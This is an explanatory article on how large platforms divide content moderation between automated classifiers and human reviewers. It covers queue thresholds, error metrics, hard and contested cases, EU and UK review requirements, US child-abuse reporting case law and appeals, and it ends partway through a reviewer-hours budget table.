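# Dividing content moderation between automated decisions and human reviewers

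## How a moderation queue works and why reviewer time is scarce

Content moderation means deciding whether material users post breaks an online service's rules, and acting on that decision. Removal is the best-known action, but a service can also show a post to fewer people, put a warning over it or suspend the account behind it. One volunteer can read everything on a small forum, but the largest platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, so automated systems settle most cases and a limited number of paid reviewers settle the rest.

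Automated systems work in seconds and cost little per post, but they have always had trouble with posts whose meaning depends on context, such as a joke between friends that looks like bullying. Human reviewers can weigh the context, but they are slow, they make mistakes too, and there are very few of them for the volume of posts.

### From upload to appeal

Most large services roughly follow the sequence described in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, based on discussions over two years with six providers, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. First, software compares each upload with databases of material already known to break the rules and blocks any match from being published. This catches copies of known child abuse images, for example, but not a new insult.

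New posts go to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples labelled by people. It gives each post a *classifier score*, which estimates how likely the post is to break a given rule. The platform sets *thresholds*, scores above or below which the system decides without a person.

In an invented example, a user posts a 20-second video of two men fighting in a car park, captioned "he had it coming". A classifier scores it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the platform's rule against violent content. The platform automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or above within seconds, and leaves up posts that score 0.20 or below without anyone looking at them. The video falls between these thresholds, in the *review band*, so it goes to a human reviewer. A score of 0.62 does not necessarily mean a 62% chance of a violation; the platform has to test whether it does.

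TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes the same split between automated decisions and human review. An automated system checks a video before it appears. If the system finds no sign of a violation, the video goes up. If it finds one, it removes the video when confidence is high and otherwise passes it to the safety team. TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut violations, such as nudity.

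Reviewers work on *jobs*, and the jobs waiting for a reviewer form the *review queue*. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes a simulator Facebook built of its own review operation, defines a job as a reviewing task tied to a specific piece of content. A user report or a classifier's flag creates a job, so jobs can outnumber posts. If two users report the car-park video an hour apart, the queue gains two jobs for the same 20 seconds of footage, and a report against a whole page can create separate jobs for the posts on it. TikTok's system may also create a job by sending a video back to reviewers once it has drawn many views.

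The reviewer leaves the post up, takes it down or passes the job to a colleague. *Turnaround time* is the time from when the job enters the queue to the final decision. If the car-park video enters at 09:00 and a reviewer removes it at 13:00, the turnaround time is four hours, even if the reviewer needed only 40 seconds. The queue's design determines whether the delay affects viewers or the person who made the video. In Ofcom's account, a suspect post may stay visible until a reviewer gets to it, perhaps with reduced reach, so viewers may see it in the meantime. TikTok's filing also describes flagged videos that go up only after a reviewer has cleared them, so the person who made the video has to wait.

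Suppose the uploader appeals. The appeal creates another job for a second reviewer, who sees from the account's other posts that the fight was a rehearsal for a short film and restores the video. Appeals like this create a lot of work. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gave them that right two years earlier. That is more than 200,000 appeals a day. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions, or about 50 million. The 30% doesn't measure how often moderation goes wrong overall, because users choose which decisions to contest.

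### Mistakes, and how rare violations are

The rehearsal video was a *false removal*, meaning the platform took down a post that broke no rule. A *missed violation* is a post that breaks a rule but stays up. For example, a real threat written in local slang might score 0.08, draw no reports and stay up indefinitely. If the platform lowers its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, it automatically removes more real violations but also more innocent posts.

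Platforms report these mistakes through two measures. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of all violations that the system caught. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the values that large platforms reported under EU rules for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. Read literally, this means that 4 in 100 of its automated removals were wrong and that the system missed 48 in 100 violations. TikTok reported a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.938. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' videos and 0.9996 for advertisements. That gap is so wide that the platforms are very unlikely to all be measuring the same thing.

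Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.00, despite a recall of only 0.52, which is possible because violations are rare. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, measures how common they are by *prevalence*, the share of views that are of violating content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 was 0.15% to 0.16%, or about 15 or 16 of every 10,000 views.

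Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts break the rules. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 52 of them, miss 48 and wrongly remove about 2 innocent posts. Those 50 mistakes would give it an accuracy of 99.95%. A system that never removed anything would be 99.9% accurate.

A small error rate can also mean a large number of errors. Meta says that it incorrectly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produce in a quarter. At 0.1%, there would be 100 million incorrect removals for every 100 billion items.

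### How much human attention there is

TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to company figures reported by IT-Online. That implies roughly 37 billion uploads, or between 33 and 41 billion allowing for rounding in the 0.5% figure. Automated detection accounted for 178,014,154 of the removals, which leaves about 6 million. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million videos.

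The number of reviewers is harder to establish. Goh (2025), in *TikTok slashes trust and safety team*, gives the company's figure of 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide. That is an upper bound on the number of reviewers, because such staff also write policies and build software, and Marketing-Interactive's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs in latest global restructuring* describes further layoffs in 2026. Even if 40,000 people did nothing but review videos, eight hours a day, on each of the quarter's 64 working days, each would face about 14,400 uploads a day and have two seconds for each.

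TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. Over the same six months, it removed about 104 million uploads there, 94.1% of them without human review. Working eight hours a day for 125 days, 3,738 people have about 224 million minutes in total. Assuming that removals made up 0.5% of uploads in the EU too, there were about 21 billion uploads. Having people review just 1% of them, at one minute each, would take about 208 million minutes, nearly all of the moderators' working time.

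These figures are only accurate to an order of magnitude. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok declared 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions in its EU report for the second half of 2025, but only 169 million in the EU's public database for the same period. The two totals should match. Headcounts have problems too, as X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators. Errors of this size don't change the conclusion, because even with half as many worldwide uploads, each would get only four seconds of reviewer time.

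If anything, the calculation overstates how much reviewer time is available, because it treats every reviewer as able to take every job. Makhijani and colleagues describe reviewers who can work only on jobs that match their skills, including language. A spare hour in the Spanish team can't be used to reduce a backlog in Finnish. They also note that reviewers' productive hours are often fewer than their hours at work, and that a single job can take from a few seconds to many minutes.

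### Three claims on the same minutes

Platforms need reviewers' time for enforcing the rules, checking the automated system, and labeling the examples it learns from.

Checking takes a lot of reviewer time, much of it spent on posts that turn out to be fine. At the prevalence Meta reports for violent content, a reviewer labelling randomly drawn views would go through about 650 before finding one violation. According to *Precision metric*, Meta's page on how it measures correct enforcement, two people may label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. The results also depend on how reviewers work. The measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their reviews.

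The same review can sometimes serve both enforcement and labelling. A reviewer who rules on an appeal may correct a mistake and also produces a training example, and TikTok feeds its moderators' work back into its models. But enforcement, training and checking call for different posts. Enforcement calls for the most harmful posts in the queue, while training benefits most from unfamiliar material, such as new slang. Checking requires a random sample that includes unflagged posts, because a platform whose reviewers see only flagged posts cannot measure the violations that scored below its lower threshold.

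More automation does not eliminate the second and third claims on reviewers' time. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people train, test and monitor the company's models and make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

### From order of arrival to ranked queues

Facebook's early system had reviewers work through user reports in chronological order. Ofcom points out that under this rule, a harmful post spreading to millions of viewers waits until reviewers have finished every older report, however trivial. In August 2020, *How We Review Content*, by Facebook directors King and Gotimer, described a replacement that ranks jobs by virality, severity and likelihood of violation. That November, Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* reported that machine learning was sorting the queue for roughly 15,000 moderators. People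 still had to read the ranked posts, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to take over that work. Earlier classifiers sometimes struggled with satire and with shifts in everyday language, and such posts went to reviewers. By May 2025, Meta was using language models to take posts out of the queue when it was "highly confident" they broke no rule, WYSU (2025) reported, and it said the models already outperformed people in some policy areas. By June 2026, such models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). TikTok was only starting to use them, according to its April 2026 filing.

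As automated review gets cheaper, choosing which cases to give people becomes more important, because a platform that can automate a job has to decide whether it should. Time spent on obvious spam is wasted if the reviewer only confirms the system's decision. Reviewing a doubtful post with twelve viewers may correct a mistake that hardly mattered, while spending the same time on an account ban could restore someone's livelihood. Anyone who runs or audits such a system therefore needs to know which cases gain most from a minute of human attention. The platform has to decide this before any reviewer has opened the case, relying largely on scores from the same software whose mistakes the reviewers are there to catch.

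## Deciding what counts as a hard case

A *hard case* is one that the automated system is likely to get wrong or one on which careful reviewers disagree. These are different problems, because a reviewer can often correct the system's mistake in seconds, but another opinion does little to settle a disagreement among reviewers.

### Three groups of cases

Most posts are easy for both automated systems and human reviewers to judge. In describing how it prioritises reviews, Meta (2024) says that a post usually either clearly breaks the rules or clearly doesn't. Reviewers don't need to see another copy of a known fake-prize advert, except in occasional checks that the system still catches it.

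Other posts are hard for the machine but easy for a person. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on tweets from a single day in September 2022, and the errors included tweets that quoted hate speech rather than expressing it. If a woman posts a screenshot of an abusive message with the caption "I get these every day", a classifier may score her post as high as the original message, but a reviewer sees the difference at once. Cases written to test software can also be clear to people. Trained annotators checked 3,901 candidate cases for *HateCheck* (2020), a test set for hate speech detectors, and in 99.4% of them at least four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

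A *contested case* is a hard case on which careful reviewers disagree even when they have the full context. The two reviewers of the car-park video reached different decisions because only one had seen the account's other posts, so the video was not a contested case.

The benefit of a minute of review differs between the groups, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. On 100 posts that are easy for both, the system and a reviewer each get 99 right, so spending a minute reviewing each post gains nothing. On 100 posts that are hard only for the machine, the system gets 60 right and a reviewer gets 95, so the same 100 minutes prevent 35 mistakes. On 100 contested posts, each of which would split careful reviewers 55 to 45, "right" can only mean the answer that most of them would give. A system that guesses matches that answer 50 times and a single reviewer matches it 55 times, so 100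 minutes of review add five matches.

Adding reviewers helps only if a clear majority of them would give the same answer. If each independently gives the majority answer with probability *p*, a majority vote of three reviewers gives it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.75 this is 0.84, a useful improvement. For *p* = 0.55 it is 0.57, and even five reviewers reach only 0.59. When opinion is that evenly divided, the platform needs more evidence or a clearer rule.

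*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models the review queue mathematically and assumes that a human review reveals how harmful a post is. That is reasonable for posts that are hard only for the machine. In a contested case, the review reveals one person's judgement, so a queue built on this assumption would overvalue sending such posts to a single reviewer.

### Where the difficulty comes from

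The remedy for a hard case depends on why it is hard. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes four causes: annotator error, instructions that don't settle the answer, data that don't contain enough information, and judgements that depend on personal values. Retraining annotators helps with errors, better instructions help with unclear rules, and better data help with missing information. Moderators encounter all four causes, usually in one of five forms.

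The most common kind of hard case appears to be a post with missing context. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) discuss a post that says "these people" are "destroying everything we built". It is a complaint if it replies to news about a football club's owners, but it may be an attack on refugees if it replies to a story about them. The reviewer needs to see the thread, and a second reviewer who can't see it would only add another guess.

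The meaning of irony and reclaimed language depends on who is speaking. A slur can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of solidarity from a member of the group it targets. Hiring reviewers from that group may not be enough to settle these cases. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 members of the targeted communities judge posts containing one of three slurs, with 100 posts per slur. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether to report a post was only slightly higher when annotators assumed that its author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they assumed an outside author (0.15). The annotators had no training and often lacked clues about the speaker's intent, so some of these posts were probably missing context rather than truly contested.

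How hard it is to judge a post with an unfamiliar language or code word depends on the reviewer. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages, but a native speaker may have no trouble with the same posts. Users can also replace a group's name with an animal emoji, and a reviewer who doesn't know the code will approve the post quickly and confidently.

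New kinds of abuse are hard because the classifier has no examples to learn from. If teenagers started filming each other holding their breath until they faint, a classifier trained before the trend began would treat the clips like any other video of friends laughing, but an adult would recognise the danger immediately. The difficulty is temporary if the platform trains the classifier on the first reviews.

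Finally, the rule itself may not settle the case. Suppose a platform bans attacks on migrants but allows criticism of immigration policy, and a user writes "send them all back" under an article about asylum law. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) identifies the line between hostility to a group and criticism of a policy as one that makes labelling harder. More context may not help, because reviewers may understand the post perfectly and still not know whether the rule bans it. Someone has to amend the rule, which is why *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) has the model use separate codes for missing evidence and unclear policy.

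### Difficulty and importance

The difficulty of a case does not indicate how much the decision matters. The stakes include both the harm of leaving a post up and the harm of removing it wrongly, such as a shop losing the account it sells through. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Repeated spam under a post with few viewers. Automate the decision and check a random sample. | An explicit call for mass violence that is spreading fast. Act at once, then have a person check the action and any follow-up. |
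| **Hard** | A possible insult between two friends, seen by twelve people. Give it one quick review if time allows, or accept some mistakes and collect similar cases for the people who write the rules. | A possible coded threat against a named person. Send it with full context to a reviewer who knows the language, and to several reviewers or a specialist if it proves contested. |

A platform that looks only at how difficult posts are to judge will neglect those that are easy to judge but severe. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked their sample of tweets five months after posting and found that only 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone, whether Twitter or the user had removed them. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and several open calls for mass violence were still up. Yet annotators agreed most on the extreme posts, so no expert panel was needed to see that someone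 should act on them.

### Practical tests of difficulty

A platform has to recognise hard cases from signals it can measure, and each of the usual signals misses some of them.

Model uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain, because it is available before anyone opens the case. It is also informative. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found on three toxicity datasets that models' confidence fell as disagreement among annotators rose. But uncertainty is different from a score near the middle of the scale. Lykouris and Weng point out that some borderline types of post are quite predictable, while a type that looks safe on average can vary widely. For example, a slang word for a gun might be harmless in 95 posts out of 100 and part of a real threat in the other five, so these posts are worth a person's attention even though their average score is low.

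Confident errors are a bigger problem. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained a language model on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The model was right on 80% of the posts where the annotators agreed and 58% of the rest. When it was wrong about posts that had split the annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", its confidence still averaged 71%. A platform that escalated only answers with confidence below 70% would have missed many of these errors.

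Disagreement among copies of a model identifies hard cases somewhat better than a single model's confidence does. Wawer and Chudziak gave 1,000 posts to five copies of one model, each prompted with a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They tried to predict which posts had divided human annotators most. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single model's stated confidence scored 0.61 and the split in the five votes scored 0.66. A method that also compared the copies' written reasons scored 0.72. None of these methods is close to reliable. Fewer than four of the five copies agreed on 762 of the posts, so escalating every such case would have sent about three-quarters of the sample to human reviewers. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their agreement can mean that they all missed the same thing.

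Disagreement between reviewers is more direct evidence that a case is hard, but the platform has to pay for at least two reviews to see it. It is also unreliable. A two-to-one split may come from one tired reviewer pressing the wrong button, and three reviewers may all make the same wrong decision because none of them knows a code word in the post.

Handling time takes no extra work to record, but it mostly reflects the format, since a text usually takes less time to review than a video. A two-hour stream with an obvious violation in its last minute takes a long time to review but is easy to decide. Handling times are therefore only worth comparing within one format and language, and even then they don't identify hard cases that reviewers quickly get wrong, such as a coded slur approved in four seconds.

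A split among expert panelists best fits the definition of a contested case, provided that they see the full context and decide separately before they talk. Discussing the split afterwards helps separate contested cases from annotator errors. For *Hatemoji* (2021), a test set of emoji-based hate, three trained annotators labelled 3,930 cases, and the researchers examined the 289 that drew a disagreement or a complaint that the case was unrealistic. After interviewing the annotators, they traced 119 to ambiguous or unrealistic cases, which suggests that annotator error explained most of the other 170. Panels are far too expensive for routine use, and members with similar backgrounds may agree on something that outsiders would dispute. They are most useful on a small sample, to check the cheaper signals.

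### How much disagreement is carelessness

Disagreement about toxic speech is very common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement. Annotators split on 48.7% of the HateXplain training posts. If carelessness caused most of this disagreement, better pay and supervision would remove it, and few cases would be truly contested.

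Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tested this by measuring how often people contradict themselves. Their dataset had 1.8 million comments, each rated as toxic or not by 4 to 10 people, and included 100,696 labels from people who had rated the same comment more than once. If each label differs from the person's usual answer with probability *f*, two of that person's labels for the same comment differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). On comments where raters split roughly 60–40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *f* about 0.176.

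Suppose that six of ten people call such a comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues estimate that 54% of the labels are settled judgements that it is toxic, 28% are settled judgements that it isn't, and 18% are slips or passing changes of mind. Without that 18%, the split is about 65 to 35, so some of the disagreement was noise, but about a third of the settled judgements still go against the majority.

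Over the whole dataset, *f* averaged 12.2%. Gordon and colleagues then scored a hypothetical perfect classifier, one that always gives the majority's answer, against each person's own view, using the same kind of ranking measure as above. It reached 0.697 on the raw labels and only 0.734 with the slips removed. In a task rating adult web pages, removing the slips raised the best possible accuracy from 79.1% to 79.5%. Inconsistency therefore explains a small part of the disagreement in these two tasks. However, the method treats someone who misreads a comment the same way every time as having a settled opinion.

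Two smaller studies approach the question differently. In HateXplain, 42.6% of the disputed test posts split the annotators only between "hateful" and "offensive". If three people chose at random among the three labels, 25% of their disputes would follow that pattern, so disagreement is concentrated between those two labels. Muhumuza and colleagues also compared the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons. Among pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive", 58.2% had more than half of their highlighted words in common. These pairs had evidently read the same passage and judged it differently, although three labels per post are too few to rule out noise.

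In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked annotators to review their own disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied. Depending on the question, the annotators attributed the disagreement to error in 2% to 21% of comments, and their answers turned out to be compatible in up to 34%. But all three annotators had already agreed that these comments were toxic, so the sample leaves out disagreements about whether a comment is toxic, which matter most for removal.

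Carelessness also produces a recognisable pattern. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of political text in Setswana, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" from the first batch to the last. When overall agreement dropped in later batches, confusion rose between all the labels, which the study links to people labelling on autopilot. A moderation manager who sees a similar sudden rise across all categories can suspect careless reviewing on that shift, whereas steady disagreement between the same two categories is probably due to an unclear rule.

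These results don't measure the share of contested cases in a real queue, because most of these annotators gave their own view of a comment, whereas a reviewer applies a written rule. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) found that specific criteria raised agreement considerably. Still, moderators with rules and experience disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum whose expert moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

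### If there is no correct answer

One objection to these findings is that if reasonable people will always disagree about a post, it has no single correct label, so it makes no sense to say that the system got it wrong or that a reviewer would do better.

One reply is that the platform must still either leave the post up or take it down. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon accepts that some people will always be unhappy and argues that platforms should think about who those people are. *Jury Learning* (2022) turns this into a method in which the model's developer states whose views should resolve a dispute. This makes the developer's choice visible, though someone still has to justify it.

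Another reply is that reviewers answer a narrower question than annotators do. People may not agree on whether a joke is hateful, but they can agree on whether it breaks a particular rule, if the platform writes the rule precisely enough and somebody has authority to interpret it. Gordon worries that precise definitions make people suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That would be a serious flaw in a survey of opinion, but it is mostly what enforcement requires, since users need the same rule to apply whoever reviews their case. However, a precise rule can be consistently unfair to the people who had no say in writing it.

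The objection is still a good reason not to score reviewers on contested cases by whether they match the majority. A platform can still check whether they looked at the relevant context, applied the current rule and would make the same decision a week later. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends the last of these checks, for self-consistency, on tasks where people can be expected to disagree. A reviewer who fails it has made a mistake even if the post has no correct label.

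## Decisions that law or high stakes assign to a person

Platforms must have people review some decisions, however confident their software is. Suppose a classifier scores a post at 0.99 and the platform removes it automatically. If the user is in the EU and complains, EU law requires the platform to involve qualified staff in answering, even if the removal was obviously correct. A platform that sent reviewers only hard cases would miss this one. Platforms therefore have to set aside reviewer time for these required reviews before they decide how to use the rest.

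### Complaints under EU law

The Digital Services Act allows platforms to automate their first decision on a post. Article 16 of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) lets a platform use software to decide on a report of illegal content, as long as it tells the person who sent the report. Article 17 requires the platform to tell users if it used automation in restricting their posts. The Act is still in force (EUR-Lex, 2026).

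A platform's duty to involve people starts when someone complains about a moderation decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge, free of charge, a decision to remove or hide a post, suspend an account or cut off its income. People who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up. The platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not do so "solely on the basis of automated means".

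The Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified" or set a minimum time per complaint. It also doesn't forbid software from recommending an answer, or require that the reviewer be someone other than the person who made the original decision. A reviewer who opens the complaint, reads the software's recommendation and is free to reject it would seem to satisfy Article 20. A manager who watches a dashboard while software rejects complaints would not, on the ordinary meaning of the words, because each rejection still rests solely on automated means. It is harder to say whether a reviewer who confirms 300 recommendations an hour, or one every 12 seconds, is enough. That may be enough time to recognize repeated spam, but not to discover that a fight was a film rehearsal. Article 20 makes no exception for complaints that succeed, so on a strict reading a platform can't let software restore posts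 unsupervised either.

Other parts of the Act affect the queue without requiring a human decision. Platforms must prioritise reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise in finding illegal content, but may process those reports automatically. Users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Small companies are exempt from these duties unless their platform is very large.

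At least once a year, platforms must publish how many reports they processed automatically, how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. They must also give indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and describe the training and assistance that moderators receive. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report the number and qualifications of their moderators by EU language as well. None of these figures shows how long reviewers spent examining each complaint, so platforms with careful reviewers and platforms with hurried ones could publish similar figures.

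### Ofcom's codes in the UK

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom publishes codes of recommended measures. A platform that adopts them counts as complying with the duties they cover, but it may use other methods if it records how they meet those duties. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June, recommends that every service review content it has reason to suspect is illegal, but doesn't specify whether a person or software should do the reviewing.

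For large services and those with several kinds of risk, Ofcom also recommends a policy for deciding what to review first. The policy should consider how many UK users might encounter the content, how severe the harm could be, and how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger reported it. Facebook adopted nearly the same factors for its queue in 2020. The platform should have enough resources to carry out its policies and meet its targets, allowing for sudden increases in demand and for the languages its UK users need. The platform sets these targets itself, but they must cover both speed and accuracy, since a team with only a time target could meet it by guessing.

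The code does call for human moderators in *hash matching*, the automated check of uploads against known child abuse images. They should review "an appropriate proportion" of the matches, depending on how accurate the technology is, and start with those most likely to be false positives. Moderators review these matches to catch the software's mistakes, so the order is the reverse of the general queue, where a post moves up if it is more likely to be illegal. A mistake could be very serious for the user, and Ofcom tells platforms to consider the importance of minimising false reports to the National Crime Agency.

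Ofcom replaced its code for user-to-user services on 30 September 2026 and again on 2 November, according to its *Online safety regulatory documents*. The September version extended hash matching to intimate images shared without consent, again with some human review. Under the *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services*, the factors that govern this review include the platform's confidence in the technology, the severity of the harm and the effect of a wrong decision on the person who uploaded the image. The November version added written plans for crises, which the law firm Reed Smith's tracker, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, describes as serious threats to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content.

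More changes are waiting for Parliament. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, includes recommendations that certain services detect previously unidentified child abuse images, ban users who share such material and use hash matching for terrorism content. These measures will probably create more work for reviewers, since a classifier for new images is likely to make more mistakes than a matching tool, and banned users have a strong reason to appeal. In 2025, Ofcom also proposed that livestreaming services have human moderators available at all times, which would mean paying them even when no reports arrived. The regulator's summary of its November decisions doesn't mention that proposal.

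### Human viewing and US child-abuse reports

In the United States, police may need a warrant to open a reported image if no platform employee has viewed it. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police, but it doesn't require an employee to view the image first. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so police can generally repeat a company's search without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether a software match counts as a search of the file.

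In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that Google staff had already identified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments before reporting them, and an officer then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled the search unlawful because the officer learned more by viewing the images than Google had reported. The court vacated Wilson's conviction.

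Other courts have ruled differently. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, reasoning that the match had already made their contents almost certain. A California court reached the same result in 2020 in a state prosecution of Wilson that arose from the same report. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that a match alone did not justify opening a file without a warrant, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

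Given this split, a platform can have an employee view each matched image and record that in the report, which allows police to view the same image without going beyond the company's search. Or it can report the match without anyone viewing the image and leave the police to get a warrant before they open the file. The report is useful either way, but a minute of review by an employee could make a warrant application unnecessary.

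This gives the platform a reason to have people view even near-certain matches, whereas Ofcom's principle favours reviewing doubtful ones. A platform that operates in both countries may need to reserve reviewers' time for both kinds of match. It also has to weigh the benefit to police against the effect on employees of viewing abuse images that the software has already identified.

### Appeals as a second route to a person

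An appeal can bring a case to a human reviewer when the software did not refer it. This is particularly useful for errors the software makes with high confidence, since an uncertainty score would not flag them. The man who posted the rehearsal video knows that nobody was hurt, and he has a reason to tell the platform.

Appeals only reach decisions that somebody knows about and is willing to contest. If a threat in local slang stays up and nobody reports it, nobody will appeal. A user may not notice that a platform is showing their post to fewer people. EU law generally requires the platform to tell them, but only if it has their contact details. Other users give up because they can't follow the form or don't expect an answer. The Council of the European Union's text allows users to authorise an organisation to complain for them, which may help some of them, but they still have to know that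 something went wrong.

In an invented example, a platform wrongly removes 100 posts by shop owners and 100 by teenagers. Sixty of the shop owners appeal because they are losing sales, but only five of the teenagers do. Shop owners therefore get 12 times as many human reviews for the same number of errors. If the platform retrains its classifier on the results, the training data will also contain far more corrections for shop owners' posts than for teenagers' posts.

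Some platforms may want software to handle the first stage of appeals. Suppose a platform receives 5,000 appeals a day and 1,500 of them deserve to succeed, which is 30%, the same share that platforms reversed in the EU figures. A reviewer takes three minutes per appeal, so reviewing all 5,000 takes 250 hours. For simplicity, assume that reviewers always decide correctly.

Now suppose software decides the appeals first. It correctly restores 1,000 posts and rejects the other 4,000 appeals, 500 of them wrongly. If one in five rejected users appeals again, whether or not the rejection was right, reviewers see 800 cases, including 100 of the 500 mistakes. The reviewers' work falls from 250 hours to 40, but 400 users whose appeals were wrongly rejected never reach a person. Software that resembles the original classifier could wrongly reject even more appeals, because it would tend to repeat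 the mistake that led to the appeal.

The platform could instead let software restore posts but send all 4,000 proposed rejections to people. That would take 160 more hours than the two-stage system and correct the remaining 400 mistakes, or one for every 24 minutes of work. Reviewers might well correct more mistakes in those hours by working on cases that are hard only for the machine. A platform that cared only about the total number of mistakes could therefore reasonably prefer the two-stage system.

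EU law doesn't leave platforms free to make that trade. A rejection by software alone seems to conflict with Article 20 even if the platform offers a further appeal, because the rejection is itself a decision on the complaint. A good argument for this rule is that someone who has already had an automated decision go against them needs a decision from a person who doesn't make the same errors, and shouldn't have to ask twice to get it. But reviewers' extra hours then go to people who complain, and people affected by the same mistakes who don't complain get less attention.

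### The Oversight Board's position

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can submit their case to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board accepts only a small number of cases, so it influences automation mostly through its recommendations.

When Meta announced in 2026 that it would use more advanced AI in moderation, the Board's co-chairs gave the plan conditional support. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in languages with little training data, and less exposure of reviewers to the worst material. They also warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that mistakes in high-stakes settings could be disastrous. They called for regular audits of actual performance, published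 test results and independent oversight.

The co-chairs thought independent oversight was necessary whether people or AI do the moderating, but they didn't ask Meta to reserve any particular kind of decision for a person. Under this approach, Meta could automate a great deal if outsiders could check the results, but an individual user would get less protection than Article 20 gives. An audit may find that a system wrongly rejects 5% of appeals without identifying most of the people affected.

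The Board took public comments on language models in moderation later in 2026. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* that October. It accepted that the models could free reviewers for more complex cases, but raised concerns about inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings and about violations in usernames and audio. Lowering the confidence threshold for review won't send a username to a person if the software doesn't examine it.

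### Working out the remaining capacity

Suppose a platform has 1,000 reviewer hours a day, after breaks and training. The budget below uses invented figures.

| Use | Daily work | Hours |
|---|---|---:|
| Appeals | 5,000 at 3 minutes each | 250 |
| Legal reports | 1,200 at 5 minutes each | 100 |
| Audits | 2,000 items at 1.5 minutes each | 50 |
| Left for discretionary routing | | 600 |

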